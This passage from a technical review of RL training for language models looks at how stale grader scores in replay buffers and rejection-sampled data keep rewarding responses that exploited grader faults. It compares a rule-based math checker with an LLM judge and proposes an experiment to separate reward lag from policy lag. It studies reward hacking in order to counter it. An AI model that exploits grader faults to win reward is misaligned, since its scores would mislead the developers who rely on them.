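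Replay methods that add an old success to a group of failures, as ARPO does, could select these exploits. A stored exploit also does harm in a group that contains correct answers. Suppose three of seven new responses are correct and score 1, the other four score 0, and the stored exploit still has its old score of 1. The mean is 0.5, so the exploit gets an advantage of +0.5, the same as a correct answer. If the exploit is rescored to 0, the mean falls to 0.375 and its advantage becomes −0.375. Deleting the exploit would only stop the harm, while rescoring it can also train the model to avoid it.

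A repair can also make the grader more lenient, as when the checker that rejected "0.5" is fixed to accept it. To measure how common such errors are, Hong and colleagues tested Math-Verify, a rule-based math checker, on 1,098 responses and compared it with Qwen3-4B, a small language model acting as a judge.

| Grader | Correct responses rejected, of 549 | Wrong responses accepted, of 549 |
|---|---|---|
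| Math-Verify | 204 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge | 6 | 58 |

The checker accepted 360 responses in total and the judge accepted 601. Replacing the checker with the judge would change at least 241 of the 1,098 scores, or 22%, from 0 to 1. If a buffer contained similar responses and nobody rescored it, training would continue to discourage about 200 correct answers. The judge would also accept 43 more wrong answers than the checker, which would give the policy new faults to exploit.

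None of the five papers repairs a known fault in the grader partway through a run. Cooper updates its reward model continuously to prevent exploits, so its results don't show how long stored exploits would keep influencing a policy after a repair.

### Samples that an earlier reward model chose

An old reward can also affect training through samples that no longer have scores. In rejection sampling, a model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model selects the best, and the model learns to imitate it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls this one of the most widely used and least documented methods of preference training. The scores aren't used after the selection, but a model trained on responses selected under an old reward still learns to imitate what that reward favored.

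*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes training in several rounds, with later rounds reusing top-performing samples from all earlier ones. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated samples, and the smaller models learned from them. If an earlier reward model had favoured padded answers, the reused samples could have passed that preference on to every model in the family.

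One reason to keep old samples is to prevent a model from forgetting what it learned. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) collects the best of 32 responses at successive stages of training, then returns to the starting checkpoint and trains on those samples, using additional methods to limit forgetting.

The effect of reusing samples from earlier rounds depends on which reward model selected them. If each round's reward model chose that round's samples, the combined set mixes samples selected by several versions of the reward model, with no scores to show where those versions differ. Ranking all the saved samples again with the latest reward model makes it possible to remove the ones it rates poorly.

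However, ranking the saved responses again can't restore those that an earlier model rejected. Suppose a model writes ten responses to a prompt and the old reward model picks a padded one over a concise one. If the team saved only the winner, a better reward model can reject the padded response but can't recover the concise one. A team that expects to revise its reward model would do better to save all ten, since storing text takes far fewer resources than generating it.

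*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes sampling new responses in each round. For each prompt, the developers generated 10 to 30 responses, usually with the best checkpoint from the previous round, and the reward model selected one. Saving only the selected responses would discard 90% to 97% of the candidates.

More recent work also reuses samples, but the grader isn't always outdated. *Do not be greedy, Think Twice* (2026) trains models to extract information from documents over repeated rounds of sampling and selection. At the end, it trains a newly initialised model on the best candidates from the preceding round. It selects candidates by comparing them with a human-made reference, so a good sample stays good as long as the reference doesn't change.

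### Separating reward lag from policy lag

The five papers on changing graders include runs with a frozen grader, an extreme case of reward lag in which the policy trains on fresh responses but the first version of the grader scores them all. In Cooper, this led to a collapse. The harm was smaller in R2M and SAVE, as measured by AlpacaEval 2, a test that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model and adjusts for length. Llama 3 won 34.5% of comparisons with R2M and 28.4% with a frozen reward model. Qwen3-4B won 53.3% with SAVE and 51.7% with a frozen reward model.

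These results don't measure the harm done by a grader that is a few revisions behind. A grader that lags by eight revisions still learns to penalise an exploit, but eight revisions late, whereas a frozen grader never does.

R2M comes closer to testing the effect of the scores' age. One of its baselines updates the reward model using scores from before the latest policy update, whereas R2M recomputes them. With RLOO and Llama 3, the baseline won 31.0% of comparisons and R2M won 34.5%. But these scores train the reward model, not the policy. R2M's recomputed scores also use the policy's hidden states, which the baseline doesn't use, so the gap can't be attributed to the age of the scores.

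None of the five papers varies how many revisions old the policy's scores are while keeping the age of the responses fixed. That experiment would take four training runs.

| | Current grader | Grader from eight revisions ago |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh responses** | Run A | Run B |
| **Responses from eight updates ago** | Run C | Run D |

Runs B and D need saved copies of the old grader, and run C rescores old responses with the current one. The difference between A and B shows how much reward lag lowers accuracy with fresh responses, and the difference between C and D shows how much it does so with old ones. Suppose the final accuracies for runs A to D were 60%, 56%, 52% and 45%. Reward lag would then lower accuracy by 4 points with fresh responses and 7 with old ones, so each kind of lag would make the other more harmful.

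The opposite is also possible. A reward model that trains alongside the policy learns from the responses the policy is producing at the time. An old version might therefore score old responses fairly well and new ones badly, so reward lag would do more harm in run B than in run D. Comparing only A and B would then exaggerate the harm in a replay buffer, where old scores belong to old responses.

All four runs should use the same sequence of graders, saved from an earlier run. Otherwise, each policy would produce different responses, which would train a different reward model, and the runs would differ in more than lag. The same grader version should score every response in a group, so that the result reflects changes in ranking rather than differences in scale between versions. The final test needs a fixed standard that none of the graders influenced. Each run also needs several repeats,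 which can be expensive. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost.

A first test would take fewer resources with SAVE. If a team skipped its second scoring pass, the policy would train on the same responses with scores one revision old, and the policy lag wouldn't change at that step. One revision may be too small to have a visible effect, so the team would probably have to repeat the test with scores from 8 or 32 revisions ago. EvoRubrics would make longer lags easy to test, because successive versions of its rubric writer differ only in a small set of added weights, so a team could save every version.
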